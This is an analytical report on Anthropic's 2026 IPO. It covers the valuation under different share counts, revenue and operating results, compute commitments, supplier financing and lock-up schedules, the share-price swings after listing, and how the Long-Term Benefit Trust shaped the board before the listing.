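Between funding rounds, the only prices come from owners who sell privately to other investors. Such trades implied a value of $1.2 trillion in July, according to *Anthropic hits a $1.2T valuation, overtaking OpenAI* (Dina, 2026), but almost nobody was willing to sell. A few eager buyers can push the price up a long way in such a market, so that valuation was weak evidence of what Anthropic could charge for a billion shares.

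Reports of a $2 trillion valuation followed in August. In early September, according to AllMind, bettors on the prediction market Polymarket saw about a 60% chance that Anthropic would end its first trading day worth $2 trillion or more, and less than a 4% chance that it would end below $1.5 trillion. Bettors in a smaller market on the offer price saw about an 85% chance that it would value the company between $1.75 trillion and $2.25 trillion. Nolan (2026) noted in *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue* that by late October, press accounts of the company's target ranged from $1.5 trillion to $2 trillion. The offer price valued the company at the bottom of that range.

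### Why two market values circulate

On November 10, when Anthropic announced its price range of $70 to $78, headlines valued it at anything from $968 billion to $1.405 trillion. Cape Fear Advisors (2026), in *How to Read an AI Headline*, traced the spread to the share count behind each headline. The low figure fits about 13.1 billion shares at $74, the middle of the range, and the high one fits about 18 billion shares at $78. The same two counts explain the choice in the title of Singh's *Is Anthropic Worth $1 Trillion—or $1.3 Trillion?*

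At $83 each, 13.1 billion shares are worth $1.09 trillion and 18 billion are worth just under $1.5 trillion. Both counts are consistent with other evidence. The smaller count was made before Anthropic enlarged the offering. Adding the 155 million extra shares and the 147 million in the over-allotment option brings it close to MarketWatch's 13.4 billion.

The larger count comes from adding the newly issued shares to those that existed before the IPO. EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s June Share Price Supports an Implied Value Near $998 Billion* (2026) used a count of about 16.94 billion fully diluted shares. The IPO added 1.10 billion and the private placement 0.31 billion, for a total of nearly 18.4 billion, worth $1.52 trillion. The Straits Times' *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026) gave a value of about $1.75 trillion at the first day's closing price, which works out at 18 billion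 shares. The difference between 18 and 18.4 billion is too small to change the rounded value.

A buyer should probably use the larger count, because holders of options, staff awards and convertible securities will eventually share in the profits too. That count slightly overstates the dilution if some of them must pay to turn their options into shares.

SpaceX's $1.77 trillion valuation is based only on existing shares, so a fair comparison has to value Anthropic the same way. On that basis, Anthropic was worth 37% less than SpaceX.

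The fully diluted value is the right one to compare with May's, since funding rounds normally use it. Comparing $965 billion with $1.1 trillion would wrongly suggest that Anthropic gained only 15% in six months. The June price in EconoTimes' calculation comes to about $59 a share, so an existing holder had gained about 41% at $83. The rest of the increase from $965 billion to $1.5 trillion came mainly from issuing more shares.

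### Revenue and what buyers paid for it

Before the S-1, Anthropic published only run-rate revenue, which is recent revenue, usually one month's, scaled up to a year. It was about $1 billion at the start of 2025, $9 billion at the end of that year, $14 billion in February 2026, $30 billion in April and $47 billion in May. Press reports put it above $65 billion in July. AllMind, which used no press reporting, found no company figure newer than May's for its September 6 preview.

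A run rate assumes that a good month's revenue will repeat for a year. Anthropic's recorded revenue for the first half of 2026 was $16.3 billion, about 13.5 times as much as a year earlier. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026) reports that the amended filing of early November revised third-quarter revenue from a preliminary $16.8 billion to $16.96 billion.

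Quarterly revenue growth fell from almost 150% in the second quarter to about 46% in the third, and the slowdown may have been sharper than that. Third-quarter revenue multiplied by four is $67.8 billion, so if the run rate was already above $65 billion in July, sales grew little in August and September. Mowshowitz blamed a period when Anthropic's models fared less well against OpenAI's, mentioned claims that demand is weaker in summer, and expected growth to pick up in the fourth quarter.

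| Date | Value of the company | Yearly revenue at that pace | Value divided by revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2025, Series F | $183 billion | over $5 billion | up to 37 |
| February 2026, Series G | $380 billion | $14 billion | 27 |
| May 2026, Series H | $965 billion | $47 billion | 21 |
| November 2026, fully diluted | $1.5 trillion | $68 billion | 22 |
| November 2026, existing shares | $1.1 trillion | $68 billion | 16 |

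IPO buyers therefore paid about the same multiple of revenue as investors did in May, although growth had slowed since. The $2 trillion valuation that Anthropic's backers had hoped for would have been about 30 times the same revenue.

A multiple of 22 is reasonable only if revenue soon grows much larger. *Anthropic, Adding It Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) gives two estimates of the following year's revenue: about $82 billion if the third quarter's slowdown continues, and about $193 billion if revenue grows at the slowest of eight rates measured from the filing. The fully diluted value is 18 times the first estimate and 8 times the second. Counting only existing shares, the multiples are 14 and 6.

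Slower growth would mean lower revenue, and it would also make investors less willing to pay a high multiple of that revenue. At ten times revenue, Anthropic would be worth $820 billion if revenue were $82 billion, about 45% less than at the offer price. If revenue were $193 billion, it would be worth $1.9 trillion. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, quotes the company's warning that it expects its growth rate "to decline over time".

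### The dispute over cloud partners

Nearly half of Anthropic's revenue comes through marketplaces run by Amazon, Google and Microsoft, according to Nolan. If a customer pays Amazon $100 to use Claude and Amazon keeps $20, Anthropic can record either $100 of revenue and a $20 cost (the gross method) or $80 of revenue (the net method). Anthropic uses the gross method, though its profit is the same either way. Under US accounting rules, the choice depends on whether a company controls the service the customer receives.

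PitchBook analyst Harrison Rolfes objected in June that this makes the company look cheaper than it is, because it increases the revenue used in price-to-revenue multiples. He estimated that the $47 billion run rate might be only $25 billion to $35 billion on a stricter count. But that count also excluded all revenue from Amazon and Google, which own shares in Anthropic, and that revenue could be 15% to 30% of the total. Payments from shareholders may be less dependable than those from other customers, but they are still revenue, so the estimate exaggerates the effect of the accounting method.

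If the partners keep 20% of half the sales, as in the invented example, net revenue is 10% lower and the fully diluted multiple rises from 22 to about 25. The change is noticeable but matters much less than next year's growth. Rolfes also pointed out that under the gross method, reported revenue stays the same if a customer renews at the same price but the cloud partner takes a larger cut, even though Anthropic keeps less.

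### An $80 billion loss and a small operating profit

Anthropic reported a net loss of $80.7 billion for the first half of 2026, one of the largest six-month losses any company has recorded. Nolan attributes $72.4 billion of it to convertible notes, which are loans that turn into shares. When Anthropic's shares become more valuable, so does the right to receive them, and the company must record that increase as a loss even though it pays no money to anyone.

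Amazon's investment shows how large the effect can be. Fortune (2026) reported in June that Amazon had put about $8 billion into Anthropic and that its stake was worth roughly $74 billion on paper by April, including $42.2 billion in notes. The April figure was based on Anthropic's February valuation of $380 billion. In May, the Series H investors paid well over twice as much per share. If Amazon's notes rose in proportion, they gained more than $50 billion in the second quarter, which would account for most of Anthropic's charge.

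AP's *Anthropic posts $17B quarterly revenue but losses continue in fresh IPO filing* (2026) put the net loss for nine months at $104 billion, including a $94 billion charge for financing agreements. About $22 billion of that charge therefore fell in the third quarter. The charge is a poor measure of how the business was doing. Earlier investors got their shares cheaply at the expense of other shareholders, but the fully diluted share count already reflects that. The charges should end once the notes convert into shares. Amazon's notes are due to convert at the IPO, according to its accounts as quoted by AllMind. The fourth quarter may still include a final charge.

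Operating profit, which leaves out the notes, is a better guide.

| Quarter of 2026 | Revenue | Operating profit or loss | Adjusted operating margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | $4.7 billion | loss of $1.7 billion | −13% |
| Second | $11.6 billion | profit of $1.0 billion | 19% |
| Third | $17.0 billion | loss of $0.6 billion | 11% |

The adjusted margin excludes non-cash donations and the cost of shares given to employees as pay. Anthropic made $1.6 billion on that measure in the first half, but had an operating loss of $693 million under normal accounting rules, so the excluded costs were about $2.3 billion. They were about $2.4 billion in the third quarter alone, if the 11% margin that Mowshowitz cites from Bloomberg is right. Paying staff in shares uses no cash, but it dilutes the other shareholders, so the more Anthropic does it, the less the adjusted margin reflects those shareholders'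 profits.

Cash flow was better than either measure of profit. Anthropic's operations brought in $3.9 billion in the first half of 2026, after using up $1.5 billion in the same period of 2025. Cash flow improved mainly because revenue grew much faster than spending on computing, or "compute". Zinner (2026), in *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic*, calculated that computing and infrastructure cost about twice the company's revenue in the first half of 2025 and 55% of revenue a year later. In the second quarter of 2026 the share was 48%, or $5.6 billion.

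The improvement stalled in the summer, when Anthropic returned to an operating loss. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, blamed the loss on computing power that the company had rented for short periods. Margins could recover quickly if Anthropic needed this expensive capacity only until its long-term capacity arrived. But it may need to rent short-term capacity every time demand rises, in which case the second quarter was unusually good.

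### Why it raised more money

Anthropic had $131 billion in cash, most of the roughly $141 billion it had raised in its history, by Mowshowitz's count. The IPO and the private placement brought in another $117.6 billion before fees, for a total of almost $250 billion in cash.

It has promised to spend several times that on computing. Early reports disagreed about the amount, partly because the October filing had no total. Cape Fear Advisors found that the filing's table of contractual obligations was blank, so readers had to add up individual deals from elsewhere in the document. Forlini (2026), in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*, and Kahn reached different sums on the same day. Anthropic gave its own total in November and updated it eight days later (EconoTimes, *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045*, 2026).

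| Reported by | Total | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Kahn, October 26 | at least $475 billion | Computing bought from cloud companies |
| Forlini, October 26 | $542–567 billion | $417 billion for capacity starting in 2026 and 2027, the rest for capacity starting between 2028 and 2031 |
| Kahn, October 26 | up to $750 billion | Cloud purchases plus leased chips |
| Mowshowitz, October 28 | about $800 billion | Computing commitments as a whole |
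| AP, November 2 | $895.4 billion | Anthropic's first published total |
| EconoTimes, November 14 | $900.9 billion | Anthropic's total as of November 10 |

Other reports put the total at $657 billion, of which Anthropic could not cancel $498 billion. That total probably leaves out $125.2 billion in lease payments for data centres that partners will run for Anthropic. Adding the leases brings it to $782 billion, close to Mowshowitz's figure. The best figure is now $900.9 billion, because it comes from the company and covers both purchases and leases. It may still be incomplete, since EconoTimes noted, when the total stood at $895.4 billion, that another $150 billion to $175 billion in estimated computing payments was not included.

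Anthropic owes some of this only on certain conditions. *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026) counts at least $121.3 billion due to Google, $110 billion to Amazon and $44.9 billion to Microsoft. Anthropic owes these amounts whether or not it uses the capacity, but pays only as the companies deliver it. Its arrangement with SpaceX is looser. Deals made between May and October give it access to up to $120.5 billion of computing through 2029, and either side could end the original contract with 90 days' notice.

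The timing of Anthropic's commitments explains its need for cash better than their total does. Anthropic must pay $70.7 billion in the twelve months after September 30, 2026, which is more than its annualised revenue of $68 billion. If revenue rises to $193 billion, those payments will take up 37% of it. If it rises only to $82 billion, they will take up 86%, before staff costs. The company expects $451.6 billion in commitments to fall due by the end of 2030, an average of about $117 billion a year after the first twelve months. To keep computing costs at 48% of revenue, as in the second quarter, it would then need revenue of about $240 billion a year. Nearly all the remaining payments fall due between 2031 and 2045.

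Customers have committed to much less. About 80% of first-half revenue came from businesses that pay for what they use, and many can cut back or leave with little or no notice. Kahn reports that Anthropic has been offering discounts to customers who sign fixed multi-year contracts, but by June it had only about $10.8 billion of contracted revenue still to come.

Dario Amodei said at a conference in December 2025 that Anthropic must order computing power years before it knows how much it can sell. If it orders too little, customers go to competitors, and if it orders too much, revenue may not cover the bills. Amodei said the company plans for growth near the 10th percentile of its forecasts, so that it could still pay if demand were weak. The cash from the IPO makes that plan more believable because it would cover the first year's payments even if revenue fell far short of expectations. However,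 all of Anthropic's cash would cover only about 55% of the payments due by 2030.

Anthropic said it planned to use the May round to fund safety and interpretability research, add computing power, and expand its products and partnerships. Oreskovic described the IPO similarly, as a way to pay for staying ahead in AI and for the infrastructure to train models. Cash from a share sale goes into a company's general funds, so the payment schedule is a better guide to where most of it will go. Some suppliers have also agreed to finance part of the spending.

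### Was the price justified?

Rolfes calculated in June that to be worth $965 billion, Anthropic would need revenue of $345 billion to $450 billion in 2030, with 30% to 35% of it left as free cash flow, the cash that remains after running costs and investment. The calculation assumes that investors want a return of 12% a year and that cash flow grows by 3% a year in the long run. At the same margins, a value of $1.5 trillion would require revenue of roughly $535 billion to $700 billion, eight to ten times the current pace.

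The case for the price relies on higher margins. In Rolfes' most optimistic scenario, Anthropic keeps 40% to 45% of revenue as free cash flow and sells $400 billion to $500 billion of services in 2030, which makes it worth between $1.15 trillion and $1.65 trillion. The offer price values the company at $1.5 trillion, in the upper half of that range. Almost $250 billion of that is cash, so buyers could also argue that they paid about $1.25 trillion for the business itself.

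There is good evidence for the growth. Anthropic told IPO investors that more than 11,900 customers had each spent at least $100,000 over the previous year, over 12 times as many as a year earlier. Revenue has also beaten Rolfes' June forecast of $35 billion to $44 billion for 2026. Even if sales didn't grow in the fourth quarter, the year's total would be about $50 billion.

Sceptics can accept all of this and still think the price was too high. Rolfes' middle scenario valued the company at $550 billion to $875 billion, and the worst at $180 billion to $290 billion. The worst case assumes that less than 35% of revenue remains after computing costs. Price competition could make that more likely, because Anthropic would earn less from each customer while its computing bills stayed the same. In September, Anthropic had already dropped a planned price increase for its Sonnet 5 model.

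Cape Fear Advisors based its sceptical case on growth alone. It assumed that, after next year, Anthropic's revenue would grow as fast as Alphabet's did in its best ten years. If next year's revenue is $82 billion, a buyer at $2 trillion would then earn 2.2% to 4.5% a year over a decade, less than the roughly 5% from a US government bond. If it is $193 billion, the buyer would earn 11.4% to 13.9%. The actual offer price was a quarter lower, which adds almost three percentage points a year if the other assumptions stay the same. The return would then be about 5% to 8% in the first case, where the low end is still bad for a risky share, and about 15% to 17% in the second.

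Between June and November, the evidence on revenue got stronger but the evidence on margins got weaker. Rolfes had called the third quarter the real test of profitability, because Anthropic would start paying SpaceX the full price for computing in July. Anthropic made an operating loss that quarter. One quarter doesn't rule out the optimistic scenario, but the offer price already assumed most of it, so buyers at $83 had little protection if growth or margins fell short.

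## Who bought and sold the shares, and how have they traded since?

Anthropic sold 98% of the shares in its IPO, and its seven co-founders sold the rest. Large institutions probably bought most of the shares on offer. Five of the seven technology companies in the $26 billion private placement already supplied Anthropic with chips or computing power. The shares fell below the $83 offer price within a week of listing, then rose by almost half to close at $121.04 on December 3. These large swings are partly explained by the fact that most of the company's shares still can't be traded. Many more will become available from December 15.

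### The sellers

According to Anthropic, the company sold 1,103,351,354 shares in the offering and existing holders sold 23,648,646. Those holders were the seven co-founders, who sold 3,378,378 shares each. *Anthropic 七名联合创始人拟在 IPO 中各套现 2.5 亿美元* (杨, 2026) reported that this was about 1.4% of each founder's holding and that each would keep between 237 million and 240 million shares. At $83 a share, each founder received about $280 million and kept stock worth just under $20 billion.

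Amazon, Google and the employees also own shares, but none of them sold in the offering. The August reports had suggested a much wider group of sellers, and The Information wrote of a plan for existing shareholders to sell. Employees and some other insiders could instead sell up to 315 million shares on the exchange from the first day of trading, 13 times as many as the founders sold.

Anthropic disclosed on November 10 that its founders planned to sell shares, and they sold at the price set on November 18, before the stock had started trading, so they weren't responding to its later fall. Tangermann (2026), in *Anthropic Founders Are Cashing Out While the Stock Tanks*, criticised them for making fortunes while small investors' shares fell.

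Novaknown's *Anthropic's Founders Locked In $280 Million Each Before Trading Opened* (2026) makes a fairer complaint. The founders were sure of getting $83 a share, while most of the public could buy only after trading opened at $111.50. Anyone who bought at that first price had lost 27% by the close on November 24. The founders' timing looked much worse nine days later, when the shares each had sold for $280 million were worth about $409 million.

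### The buyers in the public offering

Dina (2026), in *Anthropic IPO*, relayed a Bloomberg report that investors had ordered several times as many shares as Anthropic was offering, and that very large orders drove the demand. Such figures exaggerate demand because investors often ask for more shares than they want when they expect to receive only part of an order. But the later increases in the offering's price and size suggest that much of the demand was real.

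Some early investors were looking for buyers before trading began. The brokerage JonesTrading was marketing a block of up to $500 million of stock at the IPO price plus a fee of 3% to 5%. Anthropic responded that it does not recognise transfers it hasn't approved, so anyone who paid the fee risked not getting the shares.

Individuals in Europe, Australia and Japan could also apply for shares at the offer price. Financer's *Anthropic IPO* notes that the company's IPO website did not guarantee applicants all, or even any, of the shares they requested. It is unclear how much of the offering went to individuals. SpaceX had reserved 30% of its own offering for them. *Anthropic stock sinks 8.5% as AI selloff swamps record-setting IPO* (Almazora, 2026) cites data from the fund manager Vanguard showing that most of its clients who choose their own investments did not buy the shares.

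Cathie Wood's investment firm ARK, one of the few buyers known by name, had bought $90.8 million of shares by the second day, according to *Anthropic shares fall over 10% as its total raise hits $119.5bn* (Dina, 2026). That is about 0.1% of the money raised in the offering.

### The suppliers that became shareholders

The buyers in the private placement were Google, Microsoft, Nvidia, Advanced Micro Devices (AMD), Broadcom, Micron and TSMC Partners, an affiliate of the Taiwanese chip manufacturer TSMC. They bought Class N shares, which generally carry no vote. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) gives the amounts for three of them: about $10 billion for Google, $2.5 billion for AMD and $1 billion for Broadcom. The other four therefore paid about $12.5 billion together.

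Anthropic could already have expected to receive nearly half of the $26 billion later. Google had agreed to provide another $20 billion under certain conditions, and its purchase reduced that to $10 billion. AMD had promised to buy up to $5 billion of stock as Anthropic received and installed AMD's chips, and its $2.5 billion purchase counts towards that promise. Anthropic got this $12.5 billion at once and without conditions, but gave up the same amount of future funding.

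Broadcom supplies Anthropic with computing equipment, has agreed to lend to it and now owns its shares. An Anthropic subsidiary leases the equipment for a quarterly fee. Since March 31, 2026, an agreement has allowed Anthropic to cover these fees with up to $42 billion in notes, which are promises to pay later. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*, examined the contracts attached to the S-1 and found that Anthropic can never draw the money as cash. If it uses a note, Broadcom supplies the equipment and receives more of Anthropic's debt instead of rent.

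The notes carry interest of 9% a year, or 13% if Anthropic issues them during a "Breach Period" as defined in the contract. Each quarter, Anthropic adds the interest to the debt instead of paying it in cash, so the interest itself accrues interest. If Anthropic covered $1 billion of rent with a 9% note, it would owe about $1.09 billion after one year and $1.31 billion after three. At 13%, it would owe $1.47 billion after three years. If it had borrowed the full $42 billion at 9%, it would owe about $3.9 billion in interest after the first year.

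If Anthropic does well, Broadcom collects rent and interest and profits on its shares. If Anthropic runs out of money, Broadcom could lose on all three at once, and it could lose far more on the notes than on its $1 billion of stock. Anthropic may not have borrowed much so far, since Zinner describes the loans as optional for the company. After the share sales, it has almost $250 billion in cash and little reason to borrow at 9%.

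Google can make $30 billion of its funding depend on Anthropic reaching revenue targets, according to Rijo. Amazon's funding depends on amounts of computing capacity. Both the targets and the amounts are blacked out in the published contracts, so outsiders can't judge how easily Anthropic could get the money, or whether a slowdown in sales would cut it off.

Rijo also reports that Amazon's agreement caps its ownership at 12%. Zinner, citing the final prospectus, puts Amazon's stake at 14.6% of existing shares after the offering and Google's at 13.4%, before the over-allotment option. The cap is probably based on a different share count. Amazon's roughly 1.9 billion shares are just under 11% of the 18 billion fully diluted shares. Amazon did not take part in the private placement.

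### Is the financing circular?

Google paid $10 billion for Anthropic shares, and Anthropic has promised to buy at least $121.3 billion of computing from Google. In effect, Google could get its $10 billion back as revenue and still own the shares. Investors might then mistake Google's own money for outside demand and pay more for both companies' stock. If AI spending fell, Google would lose sales just as its investment lost value.

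The risk is real, but the private placement is only weak evidence of it. The suppliers paid the same $83 as everyone else, and buyers in the public offering supplied 78% of the $119.5 billion. Google's $10 billion would pay for only about 8% of what Anthropic has promised to buy from it. The rest has to come from customers, lenders or other investors. Customers already pay enough that Anthropic's operations brought in more cash than they used in the first half of 2026.

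Broadcom's notes are a better reason to worry, because they let Anthropic keep using equipment that its customers' payments don't cover. Anthropic would be most likely to need them when its sales were weak and it couldn't easily sell more shares, and its suppliers might be in trouble at the same time. *Nvidia shares plunge as Anthropic can't stop the AI selloff* (Bomey, 2026) reported that Nvidia's shares fell 14% on November 20, the second day of trading in Anthropic's shares. Nvidia's shares had lost 47.5% since October 6.

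Supplier financing may also give suppliers influence that their non-voting shares don't. Their contracts set the conditions for further funding and the consequences of unpaid rent. Zinner points out that having these rights doesn't show that any supplier has used them to pressure Anthropic.

### When other holders can sell

MarketWatch took the following schedule of lock-up releases from the prospectus. The totals include the 1.127 billion shares from the offering, and the percentages are rough because some of the shares may come from options and awards.

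| Date | Shares newly available, at most | Total available | Part of the 13.4 billion existing shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 19 | 315 million | 1.44 billion | 11% |
| December 15 | 303 million | 1.75 billion | 13% |
| January 5 | 303 million | 2.05 billion | 15% |
| January 19 | 353 million | 2.40 billion | 18% |
| February 2 | 353 million | 2.75 billion | 21% |
| Second full trading day after the 2026 results | 1.7 billion | 4.45 billion | 33% |

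Further batches follow about every two weeks after each set of quarterly results, until holders can sell all their shares. The agreements cover about 15.5 billion shares, including shares not yet issued.

The founders have to wait longer than most to sell more shares. Tangermann reports that they can sell up to 29% of their holdings after Anthropic publishes its first-quarter results, presumably in the spring of 2027. That would be about 69 million shares each, or 20 times what they each sold in the IPO.

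Anthropic's existing holders can sell up to 1.6 billion shares by February 2, 2027, but some must wait about a year. An ordinary 180-day lock-up would have kept all of them from selling until mid-May, then let them all sell on the same day. The Information reported in August that the lock-ups would be longer than usual. That was right about the last shares to be released, but the first can be sold earlier than usual.

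MarketWatch's columnist expects these releases to lower the price, but the schedule is public, so buyers can already allow for it in what they pay. The price should move mainly if more or fewer holders sell than investors expect.

### Why the price moves so much

Only about 11% of all shares were available at first, including those that employees could sell. Newspapers use the price of these shares to value the whole company, so each $1 change in the share price changes the reported value by more than $13 billion.

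A group of funds that wanted to buy $12 billion of stock at $121 a share would need about 99 million shares, which is less than 1% of all shares but almost 9% of those sold in the IPO. Many owners of those shares don't want to sell, so the funds may have to offer a much higher price. Likewise, if a few large owners want to sell quickly and buyers are scarce, they may have to accept a much lower one. On the first day, 857 million shares changed hands, equal to about three quarters of the offering.

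The small supply of shares can explain the size of the price moves but not their direction. It also makes the price a less reliable guide to what the whole of Anthropic would sell for, since nobody could sell the other 89% in a single day at anything near the quoted price.

### From $111.50 to $81.91 and back

| Date | Price | Compared with the $83 offer price |
|---|---|---|
| November 19, first trade | $111.50 | +34% |
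| November 19, close | $97.17 | +17% |
| November 20, close | $88.91 | +7% |
| November 24, close | $81.91 | −1% |
| November 25, close | about $82.80 | just below |
| November 27, close | about $91.90 | +11% |
| November 30, close | $106.45 | +28% |
| December 3, close | $121.04 | +46% |
| December 4, 9:47 a.m. | $114.44 | +38% |

The first day's close comes from the Associated Press' *Anthropic Surges In Market Debut After Biggest IPO On Record* (2026). MarketWatch's columnist gave the second day's close as $88.30, while Zinner gave $88.91. Zinner's figure is almost certainly right, because it matches the 8.5% fall Almazora reported. A close of $88.30 would have been a fall of 9.1%.

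Technology shares fell generally that day, and Anthropic lost less than Nvidia. Technology shares recovered on Monday, November 23, after Jensen Huang, who had resigned as Nvidia's chief executive, got his job back. They fell again on Tuesday, as CNA's *Nvidia, Anthropic end sharply lower as AI selloff resumes* (2026) described, and Anthropic closed below its offer price for the first time.

On Wednesday, November 25, the shares may have fallen during the day and recovered before the close. That would explain why Tangermann wrote that they had slid another 8%, while Deutscher (2026), in *AI infrastructure stocks continue their slide, but Anthropic closes higher*, reported a gain. AiSeek's *Anthropic closes at $106.45, its highest price since its Nasdaq listing* (2026) gives a low of $73.85 for that week, probably reached on Wednesday. Working backwards from the closing price on November 30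 and the gains on the two trading days after Wednesday puts Wednesday's close at about $82.80, slightly above Tuesday's.

Anthropic's shares recovered much more strongly than the market, so a better mood among technology investors can't explain all of the rise. On Friday, November 27, Anthropic rose 10.98% and the Nasdaq Composite, an index of shares on that exchange, rose 2.31%, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Stock Gains 10.98% as U.S. Indexes Rise Friday* (2026). On Monday, Anthropic rose 15.86% and the index rose 1.45%, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Shares Rise 15.86% as U.S. Stocks Finish Higher* (2026).

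By December 3 the shares had risen for six straight trading days, and MarketWatch's *Anthropic is getting fast-tracked into the Nasdaq-100* (2026) valued the company at $1.58 trillion on its existing shares. On a fully diluted basis it was worth about $2.2 trillion, more than the $2 trillion its backers had hoped for in August, although the company raised its money at the lower value.

The next morning the shares reached a record $124.17, then quickly fell to $114.44, down more than 5% from the previous close, according to 每日经济新闻's *Anthropic股价盘中创上市新高后迅速转跌 跌幅扩大至5.5%* (2026). Other AI stocks also fell after The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI was behind its revenue targets for the fourth quarter. Nvidia, Broadcom and AMD were each down about 8% that afternoon, according to The Associated Press' *Drops for Nvidia and other AI stocks erase Wall Street's gain* (2026).

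### Index funds

An index fund holds the shares in a published list, such as the 100 large companies in the Nasdaq-100, and has to buy shares in any company that joins the list, whatever the price. Newly listed companies used to wait months to join the main indexes. Several index providers shortened the wait in 2026, before SpaceX's IPO, and Nasdaq now requires only 15 trading days.

The index provider MSCI added Anthropic to its indexes at the close on November 30, according to 金融界's *Anthropic(ANT.US)将于本月获纳入纳指100，数十亿美元被动买盘蓄势待发* (2026). The shares gained almost 16% that day, and purchases by funds that follow those indexes may have contributed. Anthropic will join the Nasdaq-100 before trading opens on December 21, and FTSE Russell, another index provider, will add it in December.

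Estimates of how much Anthropic stock Nasdaq-100 funds will buy range from $4.6 billion to more than $12 billion. The highest comes from a JPMorgan analyst. Inquisitr's *Anthropic to join Nasdaq-100, with roughly $6 billion in fund buying expected* (2026) attributes $4.5 billion of its estimate to one fund, Invesco QQQ. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Joins the Nasdaq-100*, quotes the lowest estimate, from Bloomberg Intelligence. The funds manage over $800 billion, so the estimates equal between 0.6% and 1.5% of their assets. The estimates may differ because of different assumptions about how many of Anthropic's shares the index will count.

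At the December 3 price, these funds would need between 38 million and 99 million shares. Up to 303 million shares will have come out of the lock-up six days before Anthropic joins the index. If a third of those were sold, they would cover even JPMorgan's estimate. The funds' planned purchases are public knowledge, so traders may already have bought shares to sell to them, and the price could reflect some of the expected gain before December 21.

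## How did the Long-Term Benefit Trust work before the listing?

Anthropic set up the Long-Term Benefit Trust in 2023 so that investors alone would not decide who held most of its board seats. By October 2026 the Trust could fill four of the seven seats, but one of those had been empty since May, and the Trust's governing agreement was still secret. The evidence available before the listing suggests that investors could not have overruled the Trust without the founders' help, although critics had suggested since 2024 that stockholders could do so easily.

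### Who directors answer to

In an ordinary company, only stockholders can elect directors, remove them or sue them, and directors often receive part of their pay in shares. Anthropic argued in September 2023 that this makes directors put stockholders' financial interests first. Customers, employees and suppliers can bargain with a company, but the general public usually can't, even when the company's decisions harm it. A factory's pollution, for example, harms people who never bought its products. Economists call such effects on outsiders externalities, and Anthropic thought AI might create "unprecedentedly large" ones.

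Anthropic's status as a public benefit corporation didn't solve this problem, because the public still had no way to replace directors who ignored its interests. Anthropic's general counsel, Brian Israel, told Time in May 2024 that this legal status gives the board "a flexibility, not a mandate". Israel also described how the interests of investors and the public might conflict. A company earns more if it has the best model on the market early, but its safety researchers become more confident in a model the longer they test it, so a board that answers only to investors has a reason to cut the testing short.

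Anthropic's first investment documents, from 2021, provided for a "Long-Term Benefit Committee" that would not elect a director until 2023. Over those two years, the company had lawyers look for weaknesses in the design, which became the Trust. The Trust was for rare decisions with very high stakes, such as whether the company's leaders check a new model for catastrophic risks or rush to release it first. Anthropic didn't expect it to interfere in ordinary business.

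### How the Trust got its seats

Morley, Berger and Simmerman, three of Anthropic's outside lawyers, explained the Trust's legal design in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023). A trust normally holds property for particular people, who can go to court if the trustees misuse it. Delaware also allows a "purpose trust", which serves a stated aim instead. The lawyers write that Anthropic's Trust is a purpose trust whose aim mirrors the company's own. Five trustees make the decisions. A Delaware trust institution also serves as an administrative trustee, with narrow duties that keep the Trust under Delaware law.

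The Trust's power comes from Class T stock, which Anthropic created in 2023 by amending its charter, which sets out the company's basic rules. The stock lets the Trust elect and remove directors, at first one out of five. That number was to rise to two and then three as Anthropic reached fundraising targets, or by set dates if it didn't, giving the Trust a majority by May 2027 at the latest. Anthropic raised money so quickly that, according to Time, the Trust gained its second seat in July 2024 and its third that November. The board later grew to seven, with four seats for the Trust.

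Anthropic chose this gradual start because it wanted time to correct mistakes in an experimental design and thought a young company works better when fewer people have a say. The case for outside checks gets stronger as a company grows, because it affects more people.

Trustees serve one-year terms. The trustees in office choose who comes next, though they must consult Anthropic's directors and chief executive. The lawyers wanted short terms so that trustees would often have to justify their places to one another, but short terms also mean that a trustee who disagrees with the rest could lose their place within a year. Anthropic noted when Ben Bernanke joined that it pays trustees only for their time and service.

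The trustees can ask Anthropic for any information or resources they reasonably need. The company can refuse in some cases, for example to protect customers' confidential information or to avoid a clearly unreasonable expense. It must also tell the Trust before certain major steps. Under the 2024 charter, Anthropic had to give the Trust five calendar days' notice before selling or transferring stock carrying half or more of the votes. According to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a pseudonymous post on the forum LessWrong, the duty also covers the transfer of a sufficiently capable AI model.

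A right to notice is weaker than a veto, because trustees who objected to a sale would have only days to persuade their directors to stop it or to replace those directors. A Wall Street Journal report of October 2026, published in German by Bilanz as *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), described the Trust as able to block important decisions. That may be true in practice once its directors have a majority, or the Trust may have a veto under terms that Anthropic had not published.

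### The board in October 2026

| Elected by | Director | Background |
|---|---|---|
| Common stockholders | Dario Amodei | Co-founder and chief executive |
| Common stockholders | Daniela Amodei | Co-founder and president |
| Voting preferred stockholders | Yasmin Razavi | Holds the investors' seat |
| The Trust | Reed Hastings | Co-founder of Netflix |
| The Trust | Chris Liddell | Former finance chief of Microsoft and General Motors, former White House official |
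| The Trust | Vas Narasimhan | Chief executive of the drug company Novartis |
| The Trust | Vacant | Jay Kreps, head of the data company Confluent, left in May 2026 |

Investors in private funding rounds usually buy preferred stock. When Anthropic created the Class T stock, it also created the investors' seat so that investors would remain represented on the board.

Anthropic did not say who had appointed Liddell, but loops inferred by elimination that the Trust had. This is almost certainly right, because when Narasimhan joined in the spring of 2026, Anthropic announced that the Trust's appointees now formed a majority of the board, which is true only if Liddell was one of them.

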